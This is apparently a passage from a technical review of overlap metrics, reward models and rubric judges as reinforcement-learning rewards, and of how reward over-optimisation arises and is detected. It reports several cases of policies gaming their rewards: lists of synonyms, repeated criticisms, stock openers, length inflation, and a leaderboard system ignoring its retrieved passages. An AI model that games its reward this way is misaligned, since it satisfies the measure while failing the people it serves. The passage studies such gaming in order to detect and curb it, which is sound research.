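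Chang and colleagues say that no comparison between GRPO and supervised training is strictly fair. When both run for the same number of steps, supervised training makes several passes over the same 5,000 references. But the extra passes don't give it a compute advantage, because each GRPO step has to generate 32 responses before the model can learn from them, and supervised training doesn't. On these benchmarks, there is no sign that reinforcement learning on BLEU gets more out of the references than supervised training does.

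The remaining argument for training on BLEU is that the resulting 7B model scored higher on factuality than the one trained by imitation and gave shorter, less repetitive answers. However, those comparisons include only one version trained by imitation, presumably the one-pass model. Running the same tests on the 1,250-step version would show whether the advantage comes from BLEU or from the number of updates.

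### What people thought of the answers

Two people compared answers from the two 7B models, one trained on BLEU and the other on the reward model, using 30 prompts from each benchmark. Both had co-authored the study, but neither had helped set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and could call a tie. The first judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of the 120 cases, and the second in 52.5%.

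"At least as good" counts every tie in BLEU's favour, so two identical models would score well above 50%. The reward-model version won outright in the remaining 32.5% and 47.5% of cases, or 96 of the 240 judgements. Both annotators had a clear preference in only 63 cases, so at least one called a tie in each of the other 57. By this rough count from the published figures, BLEU won outright in at most 87 judgements.

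A split of 96 to 87 is well within what chance would produce, and is compatible with the two models being about equally good. It doesn't favour BLEU, although the two percentages seem to. On those 63 cases, the annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator had preferred each model about half the time, they would have agreed on roughly two cases in three. With 120 prompts, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

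Nobody manually compared the BLEU model with the longer imitation run, the comparison a developer with a set of references would most want.

### Length, formatting and "Certainly!"

The next table gives averages over all the benchmark answers. Repetition is the share of repeated words and phrases, averaged over lengths of one to four words. The last column gives the share of answers that use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting such as headings and bold text.

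| Model and training | Tokens per answer | Repetition | Refusals | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 947 | 20.1% | 3.4% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 554 | 13.2% | 4.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU | 686 | 15.5% | 2.3% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation | 1,260 | 22.6% | 1.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reward model | 701 | 15.9% | 3.7% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BLEU | 922 | 19.5% | 0.6% | 70.9% |
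| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 675 | 17.4% | 3.3% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 764 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU | 578 | 18.9% | 2.5% | 62.1% |

Longer texts repeat more words, which probably explains much of the difference between the Qwen models. Length can't explain the result for Llama, whose BLEU-trained version produced the shortest and most repetitive answers. The reward model clearly favors formatting in all three cases. BLEU can reward a heading or a bullet point only when the reference has one too.

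After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% that way. The word appears in under 1% of the references, so matching it can't have raised their BLEU scores much. After training on the reward model instead, the same two models began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers with "Sure!" Both openers were rare in the Qwen models before this training and in every version of Llama.

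Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplifies slight tendencies left over from Qwen's pretraining. This could happen because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Before GRPO training, answers that start with "Certainly!" may be more likely to do what the user asked, while answers that start differently may drift into a programming exercise. The answers with "Certainly!" would then score higher on average, and the update would encourage the opener along with the rest. To test this, one could check whether early responses with the opener had higher BLEU than others in their group. Either way, a developer can't predict all the side effects by reading the references, and should compare word frequencies before and after training.

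WildBench's separate score for creative tasks gives little evidence that training on BLEU makes creative writing dull, a reasonable concern because the reference is only one of many good answers. The 7B model scored 66.7 after training on BLEU and 67.2 after training on the reward model, up from 51.3. BLEU did better than the reward model on Llama (66.4 to 63.3) and worse on the 3B model (58.4 to 61.5). The same language model judged all of these answers one prompt at a time, so the scores would not show whether a model's stories had become too similar to one another.

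### Other rewards in the same setting

Chang and colleagues also tried three other rewards, using 1,000 prompts and Qwen2.5-7B. BERTScore with five references averaged 44.2, BLEU combined with the reward model 43.9, and BLEU combined with ROUGE-L 41.6. BLEU alone averaged 45.3 and the reward model alone 44.1. Combining BLEU with the reward model had agreed with human votes more often than either did separately, but it was no better as a reward. Each reward was run only once, so only the gap for BLEU with ROUGE-L looks large enough to take seriously, and that run also used a different number of references.

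Asking the model to reason before answering lowered the BLEU-trained model's average score from 45.3 to 38.6. The program scored only the final answer, so the model wasn't losing reward for the wording of its reasoning. The run also used smaller batches to save memory, which may explain part of the drop.

### PrefBERT and the weakness of ROUGE-L as a reward

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), a second group at the University of Maryland, got much worse results from overlap rewards. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They compared ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a 3-billion-parameter reward model and their own scorer, PrefBERT, as rewards.

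PrefBERT is a small network of 150 million parameters that takes the reference and the response together as input and predicts the rating a judge would give, from 1 to 5. Its training set has about 19,000 rated examples. The training target is (s − 1)/4, where s is the rating, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. Like BLEU, PrefBERT needs a reference for every prompt, but it can learn to score two differently worded answers as equally good.

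The test prompts came from three datasets. GPT-4 rated the answers to all the prompts, and four of the authors rated the answers to 150 of them without knowing which model had written each answer. The published overall human rating for PrefBERT, 3.36, is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets, which is impossible for an average. The table therefore gives the plain average of the three dataset ratings for every model.

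| Training of the 3B model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.27 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.20 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.18 | 180 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.52 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.55 | 258 |
| Imitation of the references | 2.59 | 2.07 | 146 |

The reward model, unlike ROUGE-L, favoured long answers. By step 60, the language model trained on its scores was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated these answers as highly as answers from the model trained with PrefBERT. But people rated them far below the untrained model's, so a developer who relied on GPT-4 would have picked the wrong model.

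After training on ROUGE-L, the 3B model got about the same ratings from people as before and slightly lower ones from GPT-4. It also repeated 8.6% of its bigrams, up from 4.7% before training. The 1.5B model got clearly worse, with GPT-4's rating falling from 3.21 to 2.62.

Li and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L's signal was too weak, since the average reward rose by only 0.05 during training. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the study by Liang, Li and colleagues, illustrates this with two responses to a request for a 66-word petition to save *The Exorcist*. One ran to 688 words and called the petition a misunderstanding, and the other was a 58-word appeal. A person rated the long response 1 out of 5 and the short one 4. ROUGE-L gave them 0.06 and 0.08, and PrefBERT gave them 0.45 and 0.82, while the reward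 model scored the long one higher.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect the GRPO update. In a group of these two responses, ROUGE-L and PrefBERT would both give the appeal an advantage of +1 and the other response −1, so the update would be the same. Small score differences only harm training if they often put responses in the wrong order. That may well have happened, but a flat reward curve doesn't prove it. The direct test is to measure how often ROUGE-L puts responses from the same group in the same order as people do.

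The choice of score probably doesn't fully explain why BLEU worked in one study and ROUGE-L failed in the other, because the two agreed with human votes about equally often on Arena data. The studies also started with very different models and references. Li and colleagues used models that Qwen's developers had already trained for chat, and their references included casual Reddit answers, web text and output from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Imitating those references cut the model's rating by a full point, so they were evidently worse than what it could already write, and moving closer to them was unlikely to help. Chang's group started with models that had not been trained for chat, had better references, and selected prompts on which the models did badly. They also used groups of eight responses instead of four.

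### ROUGE-L as an extra reward for reasoning

In mathematics, a program can check whether the final answer is right, so there is no need for a proxy as the main reward. But a reward of 1 or 0 has a gap. If all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, they all score 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from them. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, fill the gap with an overlap score:

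$$R=R_{\text{correct}}+\lambda R_{\text{format}}+\beta\cdot\text{ROUGE-L F1}$$

The last term compares the model's reasoning with a written solution. When all eight attempts fail, the one that overlaps most with the solution now gets the highest advantage. If β is below 1, a wrong attempt can't outscore a right one by overlap alone.

On Qwen3-4B, the average over four benchmarks was 73.2 before training, 75.4 after ordinary GRPO and 76.5 after the new method. The corresponding averages for Phi-4-mini were 54.1, 55.4 and 56.4. Yuan and colleagues also replaced GRPO's advantage formula with one that compares each response with every other response in its group, so the gains of about a point over ordinary GRPO aren't evidence for ROUGE-L on its own. They report a separate benefit from ROUGE-L on AIME, a mathematics competition, but each year's set has only 30 problems.

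The extra term also works as a length penalty. If the written solution has 400 words and the reasoning contains all of them in order, ROUGE-L F1 is 0.18 for 4,000 words of reasoning and 0.10 for 8,000. In one published comparison, ordinary GRPO used about 8,000 tokens on a geometry problem without finishing, while the new method solved it in about 4,000. Yuan and colleagues credit the new advantage formula, but ROUGE-L would also favor shorter reasoning. It would also penalize a valid proof that takes a different route from the written one, which matters most when several attempts are correct and only their overlap scores differ.

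### Metrics and reward models as one kind of tool

These studies treat overlap scores, trained metrics and reward models as interchangeable, and Gehrmann argues that they should. Yet in his analysis of published papers, fewer than 10% of citations were between research on metrics and research on reward models. He thinks this separation leads researchers to repeat mistakes. Early work on overlap rewards had already found that models could raise the score with text that wasn't fluent, and researchers had responded by mixing next-word prediction into the training and then by moving to metrics that compare meaning. Later papers on reward models rarely mention this work.

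To show that metrics can be useful, he tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. From English to Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. It did badly into English, scoring 59% against GPT-4o's 77% from Chinese and 71% from German.

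Gehrmann distinguishes metrics from reward models. A metric usually measures one narrow quality under a fixed definition, so that different organisations can compare results. A reward model has to score responses to every kind of request, including ones the model should refuse, and what counts as a proper refusal depends on the developer's policies. He concludes that general benchmarks for reward models may be of limited use. He also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who trains a model on BLEU can therefore no longer rely on BLEU to evaluate that model.

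### Which reward to use

Speed is a weaker reason to choose BLEU than it seems. SacreBLEU is 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model, but Chang's training runs used a slower BLEU program that was only 8 times faster. At the measured speeds, scoring all 40,000 responses in a run would take about 26 minutes with the reward model, 3 minutes with the slower BLEU program and half a minute with SacreBLEU. *TensorBLEU* calls the time needed to compute BLEU on an ordinary processor a major barrier to using it as a reward, but scoring a batch of 32 responses takes about 0.15 seconds even with the slower program. Saving memory is a more practical reason to choose BLEU, because a reward model with billions of parameters has to share the hardware with the policy.

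References are the main expense. Choosing the hardest 5,000 prompts requires references for all 50,000, though synthetic ones still cost far less than human votes. If good references already exist and the model has had little training, it makes sense to train it to imitate them first, with enough passes for a fair comparison with BLEU training. If the resulting model is long-winded or inaccurate, BLEU training is worth trying next, from the same starting model and on prompts where that starting model fails.

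An overlap reward can do little to improve a model that already writes as well as the references. A developer can test for this early by briefly training the model to imitate the references. If quality drops, the references are worse than the model's own writing. A developer who has ratings of answers against references can train a model like PrefBERT. One without references needs a reward model and a check on length, either by people or by a length-controlled judge. Where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics or code, that check should provide most of the reward, though ROUGE-L can help slightly if written solutions are available.

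BLEU is a poor choice for mathematics and, with the standard tokenizer, for languages written without spaces. For any other task, 50 groups of responses from the starting model are enough for a first check of whether BLEU suits the task. If people can't see why the highest-BLEU response in each group should be better than the lowest, training will only teach the model to sound like the references.

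## How over-optimisation arises and how to detect it

Over-optimisation means raising a proxy score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. It can happen without training, because a developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest BLEU is also optimising BLEU. This case is simple enough to work out exactly.

### The best of n responses

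Suppose that for responses to one prompt, score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and that both are in standard deviations above the average. A response with score s then has an expected quality of r·s. The highest of n scores averages mₙ, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, so the response that has it is expected to have

$$E[\text{quality}]=r\,m_n,\qquad m_4\approx 1.03,\quad m_{16}\approx 1.77,\quad m_{100}\approx 2.51$$

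An agreement rate is enough to estimate r. For two responses, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation r, and they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Setting that equal to the agreement rate a gives

$$r=\sin\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

The table applies both formulas to the agreement rates from Chatbot Arena. Chang and colleagues measured only the rates. The correlations and gains are calculated from those rates, and their accuracy depends on the assumption of normality.

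| Scorer | Agreement rate | Correlation r | Quality, best of 4 | Quality, best of 16 | Quality, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 65.1% | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| Perfect scorer | 100% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Under these assumptions, choosing responses with any scorer that correlates positively with quality, even response length, gives better responses as n grows. The gap between the score and the quality, (1 − r)mₙ, also grows. For BLEU it is 0.32 standard deviations at n = 4 and 0.78 at n = 100, so a developer who looks only at BLEU will overestimate the improvement by more as n increases.

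The correlations could be too low or too high. One visitor's vote is a noisy measure of what most people would prefer, which makes r look too low. But Arena pairs come from two different models, and r is probably lower for responses from a single policy, which are harder to tell apart. The votes measure preference, so none of these figures apply to factual accuracy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same result for a score that equals quality plus independent noise. Expected quality then rises by r² points for each extra point of score. BLEU's estimated r of 0.69 gives 0.47, so slightly more than half of any increase in the score would be noise.

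### When quality turns down

Quality can fall only if its relationship to the score changes as the score rises. For example, suppose the score is the number of words in a response, and a model's responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50. The ideal length is 300 words, and the quality lost is proportional to the square of the distance from that length, so a response loses one point if it is 100 words off and four points if it is 200 words off.

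| Responses sampled | Average length of the longest | Average quality lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 251 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 288 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 325 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 362 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 393 | 0.88 |

Picking the longest response works very well at first, and the loss is smallest somewhere between 16 and 100 samples. After that, more optimisation makes the responses worse while the score keeps rising.

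An agreement rate measured before training doesn't predict this. For two ordinary responses from this model, the longer one is better whenever the pair's average length is below 300 words, which is true of 99.8% of pairs. If training then moves the model's average length to 350 words with the same spread, the longer response is better in only 8% of pairs, and the same scorer gives the worse response the higher score in the other 92%.

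ROUGE recall rewards responses for going past their ideal length, but BLEU does so only if the references are themselves too long. A score can also over-reward stock phrases, headings or restating the question, all of which may be signs of a decent answer in moderation.

Gao and colleagues call the noise effect regressional and the downturn extremal, terms from a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. They also describe a causal version, in which longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer then raises the score without improving quality.

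### Experiments on ROUGE and reward models

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with reward models by sampling several summaries of a Reddit post, keeping the one with the highest score, and asking people whether they preferred it to the poster's own summary. The preference rate peaked after less optimisation with ROUGE than with the reward models, and the peak was much lower. ROUGE did worse even though computing it requires the poster's summary, which the reward models did not have.

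Another of their tests suggests why the reward models did better. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. ROUGE-1 would barely change, because the swap keeps nearly all the same words. However, when labellers made small edits meant to improve a summary and the edits also shortened it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

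Training can exploit that sort of error, and the reward models did eventually fail. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, letting each move further from the starting model than the last. People preferred the first policies to the starting model. With more optimisation, people liked the policies less, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's choices, as in the 8% case above.

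Because human labels would have cost too much, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the 6-billion-parameter model to score the policy's responses throughout. As optimisation continued, these scores rose, peaked and then fell.

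To describe how far a policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. For the best of n samples it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100. With d for its square root, the large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

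where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where its predictions held.

The two calculations above fit this pattern. For n between 4 and 1,000, the expected maximum mₙ is about 1.3d, so in the normal case quality is linear in d and β is zero. In the length example, quality is quadratic in mₙ, which gives a positive β and a peak. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves similarly, attributing β mostly to the proxy's failure on unfamiliar responses.

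Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. This is weak evidence that larger policies don't exploit a proxy sooner, because only two sizes were tested. A bigger limitation is the use of a reward model in place of human judges. The proxy and this reward model belonged to the same model family and could share mistakes, which would make the proxy look safer than it is.

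Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same RL formula to methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs, and measures quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4.

### Rubric rewards in 2026

Newer models behave the same way as the GPT-3-era models in these experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each prompt had a rubric of weighted criteria. A cheap language-model judge, GPT-4o mini, decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions.

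In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the grades from the training judge and the stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's grade peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's grade kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. Late in the run, the reward on the training questions averaged 98%, so nothing in the training log would have looked wrong.

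The size of the gap between the two judges' scores means little, because one judge may be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness can't explain why one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, and nobody graded the answers by hand to rule this out. They did find that the answers became less varied and more like templates late in training, which fits the exploitation explanation.

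To counter this, they drop a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion counts towards the reward every time. They score all the responses in a group with the same reduced rubric, because otherwise GRPO would be comparing scores on different scales.

| Questions and training | Best grade from the stronger judge | Average grade, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
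| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. For the smallest model on medical questions, dropping half the criteria made no difference. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have given a score about 14 points higher than training to the end with dropout. The peak scores are slightly inflated because each is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, but noise can't account for the 14-point gap.

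The same idea would be easy to try with overlap scores. A program with five references per prompt could draw two at random at each step and score the whole group against those two.

### Exploiting the matching rule

It is hard to foresee how reward models and judges will fail, but the loophole in a matching rule, such as a word-overlap score, is often visible in its formula. Policies trained on matching rules have exploited such loopholes.

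In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video and list the emotions of the person in it, without a fixed vocabulary. The usual score for this task groups words of similar meaning before comparing the list with human labels, so that "glad" can match "happy". Adding a synonym therefore does not lower the score, and another guess might match a label. During training, the model began to produce long lists of near-synonyms.

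To stop this, they multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words (k) than the human labels contained (h). They tried three:

$$P_1=\frac{1}{k-h+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{h}{k},\qquad P_3=\frac{\log h}{\log k}$$

If a person gave three labels and the model lists nine, these are 0.14, 0.33 and 0.50. The third is the mildest in this example, but as printed it is zero, and therefore the harshest, whenever there is only one human label and the model lists more than one word.

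*AffectGPT-RL*, a related paper from the same group (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model scored 68.39 without a penalty and 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with the three penalties in order. All three stopped the overlong lists, but the strictest made the reward deteriorate. Part of the drop in score may not be a real loss, because the score without a penalty includes credit for lucky guesses.

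Recall is just as easy to exploit when a language model does the matching. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two responses and explain the choice. Part of the reward measured how well the model's criticisms matched those a person had written, and another language model judged the match by meaning. When the measure was recall, the model learned to write too many criticisms, and its benchmark results fell as its reward rose.

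Switching to F1 fixed that problem only temporarily. In longer runs, the model began repeating the same criticism, and the reward for matching rose while the reward for picking the right response fell. F1 should have penalised the extra criticisms, so the language model doing the matching was presumably counting each repetition as a separate match. BLEU and ROUGE have always used clipping to prevent this kind of double counting. Wang and colleagues added a similar rule by telling the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

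### Choosing checkpoints and systems by the score

Selecting among finished models has the same effect as selecting among responses. Suppose a developer saves 16 equally good checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest BLEU. If each measurement has an independent random error of 0.5 points, the winner will look about 0.9 points better than it is, on average (1.77 × 0.5). Scoring it again on fresh prompts removes this error, but not the bias toward traits that BLEU scores too highly, because those traits would raise its score on the new prompts too.

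The clearest example comes from Krishna and colleagues, whose question-answering system ranked first on a public leaderboard that used ROUGE-L. The system was meant to base its answers on Wikipedia passages it looked up, but it evidently did not use them. When the researchers replaced the passages with random ones, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Human judges preferred the answers written with the right passages 40% of the time and those written with random passages 33% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. With a different sampling setting, the judges slightly preferred the answers written with random passages.

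The leaderboard's main score was supposed to prevent systems from scoring well without using the passages they retrieved. An answer got no credit unless the first passage retrieved was the right one. But the score did not measure whether the answer used that passage, so a good search engine attached to an unrelated text generator could score well. One likely reason the system could do without the passages is that at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data.

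This was the system that lost to human answers by 14% to 68% despite its higher ROUGE-L. Its more cautious sampling setting scored 1.7 points higher in ROUGE-L on the test set than the other setting, which is why it topped the leaderboard. The judges showed no matching preference for its answers, which won 17% of the comparisons with human answers that had a winner, against 19% for the other setting.

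Krishna and colleagues also measured how far selection alone can raise the score. For each question, they took existing answers to the seven most similar training questions. Choosing the longest of the seven gave an average ROUGE-L of 21.1, while choosing the one with the highest ROUGE-L gave 28.5. The latter was higher than the leading system's score and the 26.2 for the best-matching pair of human answers to the same question.

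### Checks and remedies

Detecting over-optimisation first requires a measure of quality that isn't used in training or selection. A second overlap score is unsuitable, because ROUGE and BLEU rely on the same references and share most of the same faults. A language-model judge is better, provided it doesn't share a weakness with the reward. In the PrefBERT experiments, GPT-4 gave high ratings to the 710-word answers that people disliked. Human judges are the safest choice but also the slowest. Krishna and colleagues' judges took about two minutes per pair of paragraph-length answers, so judging 400 pairs would take about 13 hours per checkpoint.

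A sensible compromise is to have a judge from a different model family grade every checkpoint and have people compare a few. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge per word read and 25 times as much per word written. Using it every 20 steps, on as many answers as the training judge grades in one step, would roughly double the cost of grading. If BLEU were the reward, these checks would account for nearly all of the grading cost, because BLEU costs almost nothing to compute.

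Besides quality, the evaluator should plot average length, the share of repeated phrases and the echo ratio (the share of words taken from the prompt) over the course of training, all of which are quick to compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists Markdown formatting, emojis and particular n-grams among the features that policies exploit, so the evaluator should also track the most common opening words. None of these curves proves that anything is wrong, since answers can get longer because they are getting better, but a sudden change of slope is a reason to read 50 responses from before and after it.

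Remeasuring the score's agreement with people on pairs of outputs from the current policy also helps detect over-optimisation. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, ROUGE's agreement fell to 50%, the level of chance, which was a sign that training on it would bring no further improvement. Agreement below 50% means that further training will do harm.

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the best held-out result. It needs no change to the training method and wastes only the computing done past the peak, which was 360 of 600 steps in the medical run. However, it can't raise the peak, whereas a better reward could. Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out result can also inflate that result, so final quality should be measured on prompts that weren't used to make the choice.

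A penalty for drifting from the starting model is the most common safeguard. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the reward for response y to prompt x becomes

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta_{\text{KL}}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the score, π the policy and π₀ the starting model. A response that has become e times as probable as before loses β_KL points. The price is a second copy of the model in memory, one more calculation for every response, and slower progress.

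It is unclear whether the penalty does more than slow training. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping. For a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not true quality, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. By contrast, when Singhal and colleagues rewarded only length, they got worse results without the penalty on two of the three datasets. Lian and colleagues removed the penalty because it limited how much the model could improve, but a working penalty would also do that. Dropping it is reasonable only if the developer is monitoring a held-out measure.

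Length penalties are easy to apply and effective against the fault they target, as with the emotion lists, but they can't fix other faults. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for length changed the trade-off between drift and win rate but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. This may be because optimisation shifts to the next easiest feature once the policy can no longer gain from length. A length penalty also counts against good answers that need to be long.

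Combining rewards works best when their errors differ. If two standardised scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with quality and ρ with each other, then under the normal assumption their average has a correlation of

$$\frac{r_1+r_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

If we assume that BLEU and the larger reward model have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, their average has a correlation of 0.81 with human preference, compared with 0.69 and 0.76 separately. Averaging reduces noise, but if both scores are too high for long answers, their average will be too. A better correlation also doesn't guarantee better training. Chang and colleagues found that training on BLEU plus a reward model did no better than training on BLEU alone.

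Rewards can also interfere with one another. In *AffectGPT-RL*, adding a format reward to the accuracy reward improved performance, but using all five available rewards lowered it. Wang and colleagues used a more careful scheme that gave credit for matching human criticisms only if the model had also picked the right response. Without that condition, the average over seven benchmarks was 62.8%. The published average with it is 64.8%, but the seven listed scores average 63.4%, so the benefit looks closer to half a point than two. It may matter more that, without the condition, the matching reward stagnated or fell late in training. The scheme increased the time per training step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter model, even with scoring run in parallel.

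A developer can also update the scorer as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final quality. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The extra stages would not change the effect of noise. Collecting fresh human labels and retraining the reward model each time is expensive. Huang and colleagues update only a small part of the reward model at each step and report AlpacaEval win rates 5.2 to 8.0 points higher than without the method. However, their updates use no new human labels. The reward model learns from its own highest and lowest scores, so it can adapt to new kinds of response, but the updates include no independent check on its scores for them.

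BLEU has no learned parameters to retrain, but once people prefer the policy's answers to the references on some prompts, the developer can write better references for those prompts or drop those prompts from training.

### How BLEU might behave in longer runs

Chang and colleagues' models improved when trained on BLEU, and nothing in their results looks like a collapse. But their runs were too short to show how BLEU behaves under longer optimisation. The longest BLEU run took 1,250 steps and went through its prompts once, so the policy could not fit a particular reference over repeated passes. The limit of 512 tokens per response also kept responses from growing ever longer, which is the most familiar way for a run to go wrong.

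A good final result does not show whether quality was still rising, had levelled off or had already passed its peak. Comparing the two run sizes gives only a hint. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average by 0.7 points when the reward was BLEU, but raised it by 1.8 points when the reward came from the reward model. BLEU may therefore have produced all its gains within the first 1,000 prompts. However, the larger set included easier prompts, on which BLEU is a worse guide, and a difference of 0.7 points could be noise.

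The results also depend on the starting point. It was easy to use BLEU to separate the untrained models' outright failures from their real attempts. As failures become rare, the groups contain more closely matched pairs, so good early results are weak evidence of what happens later. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power restricted the experiments.

Step counts aren't comparable across studies, because a step can involve any number of prompts and any learning rate. Distance from the starting model is a better scale within one training method, although Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods. Settling the matter would require training on the same 5,000 prompts for five or ten passes with a higher token limit, recording the KL divergence at each checkpoint, and having people compare answers from successive checkpoints. Running the reward model for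 the same number of steps would show which of the two peaks first.
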